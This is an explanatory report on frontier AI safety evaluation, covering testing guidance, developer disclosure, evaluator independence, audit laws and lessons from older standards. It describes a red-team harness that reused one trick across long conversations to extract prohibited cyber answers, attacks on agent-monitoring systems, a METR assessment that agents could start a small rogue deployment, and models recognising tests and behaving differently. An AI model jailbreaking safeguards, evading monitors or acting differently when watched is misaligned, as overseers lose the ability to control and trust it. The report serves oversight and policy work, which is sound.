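- building new evaluations, and interpreting the results of any evaluation
- attacks on a model's safeguards
- tests of agents that use tools or work on long tasks
- expert assessments of whether a model can do specialised work at a professional level
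- propensity tests
- *uplift studies*, which measure how much a model improves what people can do
- open-world evaluations, a new field

This excludes most of what makes safety testing difficult. For example, harness and budget have large effects mainly when the system tested is an agent, and the network refers readers to NIST, METR and others for guidance on testing agents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will give agents particular attention next.

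Propensity tests have the least guidance. OpenAI states in a footnote that its playbook doesn't try to resolve how to test for misalignment. STREAM is limited to chemical and biological benchmarks, and NIST's draft focuses on capabilities. This is probably partly because the usual advice on elicitation doesn't carry over. Pushing a model harder can show that it is able to solve a problem, but a tester who pressures a model until it lies learns only that it can lie, not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

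Safeguards are only slightly better covered. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether they are effective or to compare them between models. OpenAI recommends matching the test to the strongest attack that the safeguards are supposed to withstand. UK AISI did this with GPT-5.5 by building a custom harness that reused one successful trick throughout long conversations. The harness got prohibited answers to all kinds of malicious cyber requests that OpenAI had supplied. A tester who tried only simple prompts might have concluded that the safeguards worked.

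Even within capability testing, researchers at Princeton think NIST's draft is too narrow because it barely covers reliability. An agent that succeeds on 70% of attempts might always fail on the same tasks, which its user could learn to avoid, or it might fail unpredictably on any task. Its average score would be the same either way. The researchers tested 14 models and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy, so the gap in the draft matters to anyone who plans to leave an agent unsupervised.

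Biological testing has had more attention than most areas, but NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) describes a group that was still developing ways to compare organisations' results in August, a year after STREAM.

### Do developers' reports follow the guidance?

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) is the most detailed check, grading the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. Of 23 criteria, 8 were fully satisfied by at least one report and another 8 were at best partly satisfied. No report satisfied the other 7, which included giving an example question, fully describing the elicitation and stating what evidence would overturn the conclusions.

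The best-reported test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable STREAM criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Claude and 5 of 19 for Gemini. These reports came out before STREAM, so the results show how much developers disclosed without it. Reed and colleagues chose some of the most detailed reports, so typical reports would probably have met fewer criteria. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, but they asked the companies to comment on the grades.

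One case shows why the missing details matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, using an easier version with one correct choice per question. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that helped create the test, later ran the version it recommends, in which the model must find every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI did nothing improper, since it had said which version it used and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. Still, a reader of OpenAI's report could easily have concluded that o3 was no more dangerous than o1.

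Some developers disclosed much less than others. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists more than ten chemical and biological evaluations for Claude 4 Opus and none for DeepSeek R1.

Some reports from 2026 are more informative, although a few good examples can't show what most developers do. In its own published account of testing GPT-5.5, SecureBio reported that it tested two pre-release versions between 2 and 9 April with the biological content filter switched off, so readers can tell that the scores measure the model's knowledge and not the filter. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how the result changes with each way of counting cheating, the kind of disclosure OpenAI had asked for a month earlier.

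OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also discloses that the company generally used GPT-5.5's safety results as a proxy for those of GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model in a setting that uses more computing power in parallel. OpenAI tested Pro separately where it thought the setting could materially affect the risk. This may be a reasonable way to save time, but UK AISI's results suggest that extra computing power can matter a lot, especially on cyber tasks.

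## AI safety evaluation: independence, access and the first audit laws

Testers can agree on what a report should contain, but a developer decides whether they can test its model. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a few large companies. American states have started to write laws about this. California passed two on AI auditors in September 2026, and Illinois will require the largest developers to have an annual audit from 2028.

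### How evaluators get access

Most outside evaluators have only *black-box* access, which means they can send a model prompts and read its answers, like any customer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that only a few get early or privileged access. The rest can't test a model before its release or examine models a company uses only internally. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), researchers who probe models also risk losing access or facing legal threats. Some have therefore asked for a *safe harbour*, a guarantee that nobody will punish good-faith testing.

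Developers have also given invited evaluators very little time and withheld details the evaluators wanted. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an evaluator should record a plan before testing, including the evidence it needs, and should be free to conclude that the evidence was insufficient. Otherwise a developer could gain by withholding evidence that would have revealed a problem, because the evaluator would report finding no problems.

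In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies, with privileges like those of employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests giving these evaluators the same access as senior staff who do similar work, and guaranteeing it by contract so that the developer can't restrict it partway through an assessment. It also suggests rotating evaluators, because they may become less critical as they get to know the people they are assessing.

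Kalkar and colleagues worry that embedded evaluators will end up answering the developer's questions instead of the public's. That is a real risk, but evaluators can find some faults only by working inside the developer. According to METR's *Updates* page, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI also found new ones.

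Developers have good reason to be careful about whom they give access to, since a leak could expose an unreleased model or a weakness in its safeguards. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Attackers still stole one of METR's access keys in 2026, though it was for public models, and METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. After incidents during testing in August 2026, OpenAI tightened its conditions for outside testers.

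### What METR could publish

Some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit reports to the developer for approval. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with better terms, which began in February 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, and gave it non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against efforts to stop it.

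The companies could not veto the public report, but they could remove their own non-public information from it. METR explicitly noted a removal only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. The companies saw a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

Any company could also leave the pilot silently before approving the use of its information. Readers therefore know that the four named companies stayed, but can't tell whether a fifth joined, did badly and left. This is publication bias again, except that the missing result could be a company's instead of a drug trial's. METR could solve this by announcing the participants before testing starts, though some companies might then refuse to take part.

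METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies influenced which redactions it challenged. It dropped some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its assessment, which is ordinary caution. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which is a bigger loss because a regulator would want to know which company has the weakest safeguards on its agents.

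### Who pays

METR is funded by donations. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments. But it accepts free computing from the companies it assesses. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of an attack involving Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model took part, used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. METR could have paid for these credits with less than 1% of its new funding, but a smaller evaluator might have had to accept them or abandon the investigation.

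Apollo Research charges developers market rates. Under its rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses any work where its pay depends on the result and takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company stay out of that company's evaluation.

These rules prevent a developer from buying a particular answer, but Apollo still has a reason to keep its clients happy. An evaluator with five clients that pay equal fees risks a fifth of its income when it publishes a harsh report on one of them. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. An evaluator that specialises in frontier developers will find this dependence hard to avoid because there are so few of them.

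Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropy unpredictable and proposes that developers pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, would organise the first contributions. A fund would help only if somebody other than the developer chose the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues also favour a fund, with a separate administrator. They add that evaluators and developers' staff often share social networks and views about AI risk, which no payment scheme would change.

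### Four levels of assurance

A company that has passed an audit may have undergone a few weeks of testing or several years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Several versions of one system, plus a little internal information | Problems elsewhere in the company, and most deliberate deception |
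| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the inner workings of one or more systems, unredacted documents and staff interviews | Subtle errors and much deliberate deception |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The full inner workings of models, and any other area of concern | Some well-hidden deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All the company's systems, computing hardware and management | Nothing major, if the method works |

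The level describes how confident the auditors are in their conclusions, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 audit could conclude, with high confidence, that a company's safeguards are very poor. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers, and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced ones. They count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. Nobody can yet carry out an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit.

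Suppose a company has a well-guarded public chatbot and an internal research agent that can change its own permissions. An accurate AAL-1 audit of the chatbot could still give a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error* and argue that auditors should assess the whole company. Because an audit can go out of date within days, for instance if the company lets the chatbot use a new tool, they also want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

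The levels don't specify which tests auditors must run, so two AAL-2 audits could be hard to compare. The paper also doesn't settle how auditors should be paid, though it calls for exploring alternatives to fees from the audited company. Its many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and the testing company UL Solutions, all of which would probably have more work if developers adopted the proposal.

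### Other attempts to set the terms

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a developers' industry group, had earlier listed three reasons to bring in outsiders. They can confirm the developer's work by rerunning its tests or checking its reasoning, test the same safety claims with their own methods, or add people or specialist knowledge to the developer's team. This third kind of help is useful, but a biologist who helps a developer design a test is not an independent check on it.

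The Frontier Model Forum's report describes what its members do and sets no requirements. The members decide when to call in assessors and how deep the assessment goes. The report does not cover broader auditing or legal compliance.

In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts shared software projects, launched the Appia Foundation to turn international standards into criteria that assessors can check. Three of its 13 initial members, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, are major AI developers. The others are Siemens, Schneider Electric, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Ericsson, Arm, Mastercard, Nemko, Naaia and Armilla AI. Anthropic, Meta, METR and Apollo are not on the list. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that it helped found Appia partly so that institutions in different countries could trust each other's work.

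Appia plans to let evidence pass down the supply chain. If a developer shows that its model meets a criterion, a bank that builds a product on the model could reuse that evidence instead of repeating the assessment. This would avoid much duplicated work, but Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should not transfer automatically to a new setting. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat window may behave differently once the bank lets it move money. Appia's approach seems safest for facts that stay the same in every product, such as how the developer protects the model from theft, and much less safe for the model's behaviour.

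Evaluators have written terms too. METR says on its *Careers* page that it contributed to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum on the minimum conditions for outside evaluations. If only one evaluator turns down poor terms, it loses access, and the developer can invite a less demanding one. The standard will have much more force if most well-known evaluators insist on it.

### California's two laws

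Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates an official status for *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. California's Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria and set up an application process by 1 January 2028, according to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The first IVOs may come after that date.

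An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Apollo already had much the same rule. The agency must create procedures for suspending or removing an IVO for reasons that include conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses. Starting at least a year after its designation, each IVO must send the agency and the legislature annual reports on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

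Companies don't have to hire an IVO, but doing so may help them in court, because an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence if somebody sues over harm from their AI. The bill's first version would have given developers much stronger protection. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing could prove otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

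Legislators also dropped a planned state commission that would have written minimum standards for legal compliance and stricter ones for safety. The commission was still in the version that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee was analysing in July 2026. Under the final law, the agency consults working groups, considers existing standards, and asks each applicant to propose its own benchmarks and methods. California is therefore relying on evaluators to agree on most of the technical standards.

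AB 1405 requires the agency to open a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct covered audits. SB 813 defines a covered audit as a check on the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a test of what a model can do may well fall outside the definition. The public will be able to report misconduct, and an auditor who breaks the rules can be removed from the register and referred to the attorney general.

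The rules on changing jobs got weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. An earlier version, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit, and from auditing where a relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An auditor could apparently give a company a favourable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ended. Brundage and colleagues had recommended cooling-off periods in both directions.

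### Illinois, Congress and the European Union

Illinois went further than California by making audits compulsory in SB 315, which dates from July 2026. Kalkar and colleagues compare the law with the main federal proposals as they stood in October.

| Law or bill | Status | Who must have an audit | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law | Nobody | Voluntary |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Large frontier developers | Yearly, from 2028 |
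| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Developers of frontier models | Every six months |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Very large frontier developers | Every six months |

The Illinois audits cover catastrophic risks. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, but the law names no body to decide who qualifies. The financial independence requirement could also be hard to apply, since an auditor that depends on fees from the companies it audits is independent only in a loose sense.

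Both federal proposals would license auditors. CAISI would do most of the licensing under the Great American AI Act, and the Department of Commerce would do it under the FRONTIER AI Act. The Great American AI Act would also override some state AI laws and protect auditors from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That protection might attract more auditors, but it would remove one of the main penalties for a careless audit.

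The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025 is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as running their own tests. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they search early and can't find anyone qualified. They also agree to give evaluators appropriate access, but the code doesn't define what that means in practice. Brundage and colleagues judge that the code covers misuse and unintended behaviour more fully than the frontier AI laws of California and New York.

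The EU has also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Those for uses such as screening job applicants will now begin in December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices in August 2028. Delays at Europe's standards bodies were a large part of the reason, and when the European Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, it wanted to tie the start of the duties to the standards being ready. But some governments had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules, and companies had lobbied for more time, so the duties might have been postponed even if the standards had been finished.

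### Are audits premature?

Opponents of compulsory audits say, correctly for now, that the field lacks agreed standards and qualified auditors. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. The Forum has an interest in the question because its members would face the audits, but Kalkar and colleagues, who support IVOs, also say there are few qualified evaluators. A weak audit could do harm by reassuring customers about a dangerous system.

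The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded opposition from industry associations, including TechCA, to an earlier version of AB 1405, California's plan for a register. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimated that this version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

Supporters reply that few people will train as auditors, and few organisations will pay to develop standards, until somebody has to buy audits. Brundage and colleagues want governments to create that demand by writing audits into their purchasing rules. They also want AI to get serious oversight before a disaster, noting that other industries often got it only afterwards. The United States, for example, tightened its drug regulation after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937.

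AI evaluators still have no agreed way to judge a model's safeguards or its tendency to deceive, and a legal deadline won't necessarily produce one. European legislators set a deadline for the high-risk rules, then postponed it after the standards came late. Supporters can take some encouragement from the history of drug trials, because companies learned to run controlled trials after Congress required them in 1962, but by then experts could already describe a good trial.

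How much the shortage of auditors matters depends on how many audits the law requires. A team that needs three months for each audit can do four a year, enough to audit two developers every six months. Ten developers would need five such teams, which the field could plausibly have in a couple of years. But Kalkar and colleagues also want IVOs to assess risky uses of AI throughout the economy, and five teams would be far too few for that. The case for compulsory audits is therefore much stronger for a handful of frontier developers than for the wider economy, as long as the auditors claim no more confidence than an AAL-1 or AAL-2 audit can support.

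Illinois requires its first audits in 2028, but by then California may have only just opened its application process for IVOs, and its register of auditors may still be a year away. The first developers to face a compulsory audit may therefore have to choose an auditor that no state has vetted.

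## Why some norms lasted, and whether the reasons carry over to AI

In *A World of Standards but not a Standard World*, Timmermans and Epstein (2010) reviewed the sociological research and concluded that many standards, perhaps most, never catch on. Testers now writing rules for AI would like to know what set the successful ones apart.

| Norm | Trigger | Authors | Gatekeeper | Cost of spotting a breach | Years from proposal to wide use | Later law | Main failure |
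|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised drug trials | Patients who recovered anyway | Statisticians and doctors | MRC, then FDA | High: an expert must study the trial | About 25 (1948 to 1970s) | 1962 Act, 1970 rules | Most companies ignored it until the law |
| CONSORT | Papers too vague to judge | Trial specialists and editors | Journals | Moderate: a careful reading | 12 for endorsement (1996–2008) | None | Journals endorsed it but seldom checked |
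| Trial registration | Hidden trials | Journal editors | Leading journals | Seconds for a missing entry, hours for a switched outcome | 19 (1986–2005) | 2007 Act | Missing results, switched outcomes |
| Covid outcome sets | Pandemic | WHO group and Chinese teams | None | Low: read the registry | Agreed in 2 months, wide use not shown | None | Came after many trials had started |
| ISO 29119 | Overlapping older standards | ISO working group | None | High: each firm picks its own processes | Not shown after 13 | None known | Many testers rejected it |
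| DO-178 | Need for a method the FAA would accept | Aircraft makers, suppliers, regulators | FAA | Moderate: tools measure coverage | A few (early 1980s) | FAA accepts it as one way to comply | Full coverage can miss faults |
| Audited database benchmarks | Exaggerated sales figures | Competing vendors | Their own council | High, but rivals pay | 4½ (1985–1989) | None | Vendors tuned products to the test |
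| Shared speech tests | Funders' distrust | Funder, NBS, researchers | DARPA | Low: one scoring program | 8 (1985–1993) | None | Neglect of whatever the score left out |
| Machine learning leaderboards | Scores nobody could compare | Academics and companies | Site operators | Low on a server, high for contamination | 2 (Chatbot Arena, 2023–2025) | None | Contamination, selective publication |
| AI safety reporting | Vague reports on dangerous abilities | Evaluators, institutes, developers | None yet | High: often needs inside access | Not reached after 1 | California and Illinois, 2026 | Reports omit key details |

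The years are approximate because hardly anyone recorded when a norm became standard practice. Five of the ten norms clearly took hold: randomised trials, registration, DO-178, audited database benchmarks and shared speech tests. CONSORT partly succeeded. Leaderboards are popular but repeatedly lose their usefulness, and AI safety reporting is too new to judge.

### Enforcement, visibility and self-interest

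Four of the five norms that took hold had a powerful outside gatekeeper. Registration is the clearest example, since campaigners spent 18 years arguing for it with little effect before a few editors made it a condition of publication. But the database vendors' norm took hold without an outside gatekeeper, so one isn't always necessary.

A gatekeeper is not always enough to make a standard last, either. In 1985 the US Department of Defense published criteria for rating the security of computer systems, nicknamed the Orange Book. The government bought a lot of computers and hoped its purchasing rules would raise standards across the industry. In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Lipner (2015) recounts that the government and commercial vendors invested heavily in the scheme and then largely abandoned it. In *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World*, Schneier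 (2001) blames expensive testing, a shortage of laboratories, and ratings that didn't suit civilian customers.

The ten cases give surprisingly little support to the idea that a norm lasts longer when outsiders can easily see when someone breaks it. Checking a rival's database benchmark took skilled engineers, but that norm lasted because vendors were happy to pay them. The strongest counterexample is the reporting of American clinical trials. Anyone can look up for free which trials are overdue to report their results, yet sponsors reported fewer than half on time.

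Some norms lasted because they benefited the people who followed them. Speech researchers found the shared tests so useful that they ran them hourly, and honest database vendors needed buyers to believe their figures. Chatbot Arena shows the limits of this explanation, because developers had a strong incentive to join the leaderboard but an even stronger one to game its rules. Appearing on it was so valuable that they entered many private versions of a model and published the score they liked.

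### Why one of these is rarely enough

The threshold model shows how these three explanations differ. In the simple version, a group gains one unit from each other group using a method, and a gatekeeper's benefit *g* lowers its threshold from *c*, the cost of the method, to *c* − *g*. Now suppose that *c* is a yearly cost and that the method is worth *s* even to a group that uses it alone. The threshold becomes

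*c* − *g* − *s*.

A gatekeeper's reward and a benefit from the method itself have the same effect in this formula. If *c* is 30, 30 units of either will lower the threshold to zero. But if the gatekeeper withdraws its reward when only 12 other groups have joined, each group is giving up 30 units for something worth 12, and will drop out. A speech laboratory that gets 30 units of value from its own daily testing will carry on whatever the funder does.

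Easy detection isn't in the formula at all, because it affects what groups do after they have joined. Suppose a group can claim to follow the method but quietly skip the inconvenient part, gaining *d* units. If it has a probability *p* of being caught and would then lose *L* units, it has a selfish reason to be honest only when

*pL* ≥ *d*.

If a cheat gains 10 units by cheating and loses 50 when caught, somebody has to catch at least one cheat in five to deter cheating. With overdue trial results, the chance of being caught, *p*, was close to 1, but the FDA collected no fines, so the loss, *L*, was small. With CONSORT, an editor could reject the paper, a serious loss, but most journals didn't check, so *p* was small. The expected loss, *p* × *L*, was low in both cases. This is why a gatekeeper and easy detection can each look useless alone and still work well together.

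The model also explains the Orange Book's failure reasonably well. Government sales supplied *g*, but a company that sold mostly to civilians got little of it and still paid the full cost of certification.

### Who wrote the rules, and who could change them

Shared authorship probably helped DO-178 win the acceptance that ISO 29119 never got. The database vendors and speech researchers also helped write the tests they would take. Forestry had a dispute similar to the one over 29119. Timmermans and Epstein describe how the World Wildlife Fund, an environmental group, helped set up the Forest Stewardship Council to certify timber. The forest industry had only one of the Council's three chambers. Forest companies argued that whoever pays for compliance should write the standard, and they founded rival certification bodies.

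Clinical trial registration is the strongest counterexample to the idea that the people who must follow a rule need to help write it. Journal editors wrote the rule, drug companies and universities had to follow it, and registries gained thousands of new entries within months. The companies couldn't easily start a journal to rival *The Lancet*. Helping to write a rule therefore seems to matter most when the people who dislike it can go elsewhere.

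It can also let interested parties shape a standard in their own favor. The database vendors agreed to drop terminals from their cost calculation, which made every vendor's system look cheaper. Timmermans and Epstein note the same danger in committees on medical treatment, where drug companies may sponsor both the evidence and the members' research.

All five norms that took hold also changed. NBS improved the speech tests within months, and the database council retired its first benchmark after about six years. But the ISO committee also revised the main parts of 29119, and there is still no good evidence that most testers use it. Being able to revise a norm may help it stay in use more than it helps it get adopted.

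Standards can also be too flexible. Timmermans and Epstein report that loose standards often work better than rigid ones, because users have to adapt them to local conditions. But they cite UNIX as a warning. In the 1980s it looked like the obvious choice for a common operating system, but so many designers made their own versions that programs no longer worked across different computers, which had been the point of having a standard. ISO 29119 may have a milder form of this problem, since each company chooses its own processes.

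### When passing the audit becomes the goal

Even a widely followed standard can stop improving the work it covers. In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power examines how auditing grew rapidly in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, spreading from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. He worries that auditors tend to check an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself, so the organisation learns to produce paperwork that is easy to audit.

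By 2006, more than 775,000 firms worldwide were certified under ISO 9000, a family of standards for quality management. Yet Timmermans and Epstein cite research on Japanese companies that paid for the audit as marketing and left their management unchanged. Some company officials considered the certificate an "empty shell".

California's SB 813 could produce something similar, because its covered audits check a company's controls. An AI developer could have excellent written procedures for testing its models and still have a dangerous model. Auditors can reduce this risk by running some tests themselves. Similarly, the FAA requires measured coverage for aircraft software, which reduces risk more than a written promise would.

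Josephine Maltby disputed the critique in a response titled *There is no such thing as audit society*, and Power accepts in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019) that auditing doesn't inherently undermine an organisation's values and may add to them. The database benchmarks fit that more hopeful view because their auditors checked measured speeds against an exact specification, which left much less room for ritual.

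### The trouble with studying survivors

All ten norms left plenty of records, but most failed norms, such as a committee checklist that nobody used, leave few. This affects all five explanations, because a feature that most successful norms share may be just as common among the failures.

Suppose people propose 100 norms, and those who will be tested help write 60 of them. Ten norms last, and six of those are from the 60. Someone who studies only the ten that lasted will notice that the people being tested helped write most of them. But 10% of the norms they helped write lasted (6 of 60), and so did 10% of the others (4 of 40), so their help made no difference.

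Ten cases are also too few to separate the effects of five causes, which can be present or absent in 32 combinations. The cases are not independent either, since some of the same journals appear in both the CONSORT and registration cases, and STREAM deliberately copied CONSORT.

The causes are hard to separate even within a single case. When the journal editors acted in 2004, New York had just sued GlaxoSmithKline, an earlier law had already created a registry, and the most prestigious journals were willing to act together. Any of these might have been essential. So the cases are more useful for showing how each explanation could be wrong than for ranking the explanations.

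### Microsoft's eight industries

Microsoft has also looked to older fields for lessons about AI. In December 2024 it brought together experts on civil aviation, cybersecurity, financial services, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. Its *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, published in 2025, draws on their eight case studies.

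The experts described two broad approaches. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants, drugs and medical devices require strict tests before use. These requirements give strong assurance but are expensive and slow to change, and they were often introduced after well-documented disasters. Cybersecurity tests and bank stress tests may serve mainly to reveal risks, without automatically triggering a penalty. Experts in all eight fields agreed that early decisions about how to test are hard to undo.

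That last point should worry anyone who wants to lock in AI testing rules quickly. It also supports writing laws that specify how to choose tests instead of which tests to use, as California has mostly done.

Microsoft concedes that "no analogy perfectly fits". It finds genome editing and nanoscience the most instructive because their risks, like those of AI, depend heavily on the application. This is a fair point about general-purpose technology, but it is also convenient for a company that sells AI, since it suggests that much of the testing should happen after a customer has chosen a use. However, a model that can help someone make a weapon already has that ability before a customer chooses how to use it.

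Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation* gives a better reason for caution, which is that a generative model accepts a huge range of inputs and produces equally varied outputs. A drug trial can concentrate on one disease and one main outcome, but no trial like that could cover everything people do with a chatbot.

In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, the lawyer Stewart Baker reviews 60 years of attempts to secure computers by setting standards and testing against them, and calls the result "at best a partial success". Software security is probably the closest of the eight fields to AI, because the product changes constantly and attackers look for whatever the testers missed. Its poor record therefore deserves more weight than the success of aircraft certification.

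### Years for norms, months for models

METR's November estimate is that time horizons (the length of task a model completes half the time) double about every 3.6 months, or increase roughly tenfold each year (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). At that rate, if a new norm took as long to establish as the older ones did, time horizons would double many times first.

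| Norm | Time taken | Doublings at 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 25 years | 83 |
| Registration, from the first proposal | 19 years | 63 |
| CONSORT, for endorsement only | 12 years | 40 |
| Shared speech tests | 8 years | 27 |
| Audited database benchmarks | 4½ years | 15 |
| Chatbot Arena | 2 years | 7 |
| Registration, from the editors' rule | 13 months | 4 |
| Covid outcome sets, for agreement only | 2 months | Less than 1 |

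This shows that even the database council, a fast and well-motivated group, would be far too slow if it had to start again with each generation of models. The fifteen doublings are not a forecast, since they would multiply the time horizon by more than 30,000 and no one knows whether the trend will last that long.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that equal multiples of task length don't represent equal progress, since moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models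 than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

A more serious objection is that these tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's trend with the time horizons OpenAI and Google report from inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. This gap is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to AI. It matters less for the comparison with norms, because even if time horizons on real work took twice as long to double, the database vendors' 4½ years would cover nearly eight doublings.

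Many norms don't depend on what is being tested, so the comparison is too pessimistic in one way. Doctors have used concealed allocation in trials of drugs that nobody had imagined in 1948. A rule that testers should disclose the harness, or choose their main measure before they see the results, will make as much sense for next year's models as for this year's. Such rules will still be useful if they take a few years to settle, but particular questions, time limits and token budgets go out of date much faster.

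METR's own time-horizon tests show how fast a task set can become saturated. METR published its first set in March 2025 and added longer tasks in January 2026 (METR, 2026). By March 2026, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, described the set as nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, METR added still harder tasks.

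The database council has the most useful remedy for tests that become less informative over time. It replaced old benchmarks for all its members at once and kept the time for challenges short. A 60-day review would last just over half of one doubling time. The speech researchers' practice of using new recordings in each round also still works, if someone pays for the new material.

New norms can spread faster if toolmakers build them into software. Timmermans and Epstein note that statistical significance testing spread through sociology largely because statistics programs included it. In the threshold model, good software lowers *c*, the burden of following the method. A testing toolkit like Inspect could do the same by recording the model version, token limit and prompts by default, so that leaving them out would take effort.

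AI might also help write the replacement tests, though it isn't yet good at this. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the newest models had reached "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. The shortage of good tests may therefore ease within a few years, although people would have to decide how much to trust tests that models write.

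### Models that recognise a test

Unlike the pill being tested, patients and doctors can behave better because they are in a trial. Medical researchers have long dealt with this by blinding them to who gets which treatment. AI testers can try something similar by making a test look like ordinary use.

Blinding sometimes fails, so trial investigators have sometimes asked patients to guess which treatment they received. Apollo ran a similar check when it reported how often GPT-5.5's written reasoning showed suspicion that it was being tested. The check is useful, but it misses any suspicion that doesn't appear in the written reasoning.

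Processor benchmarks are a second precedent. Intel's compiler contained a shortcut that relied on advance knowledge of one SPEC program, so in a limited sense the compiler detected its test. SPEC could forbid the shortcut because experts could work out what the compiler was doing. Nobody can yet inspect a large model as well as those experts could inspect a compiler, so a ban on behaving differently under test would be very hard to enforce.

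The most dependable older remedy is probably to continue monitoring after testing. Microsoft's experts warned that the emphasis on testing drugs before sale may mean they are monitored less afterwards. The case for monitoring is stronger for AI, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently in real use. However, monitors may find a problem only after it has done harm. Developers can reduce that risk by watching how a model behaves in limited internal use before they release it widely, although a model with dangerous abilities could do damage there too.

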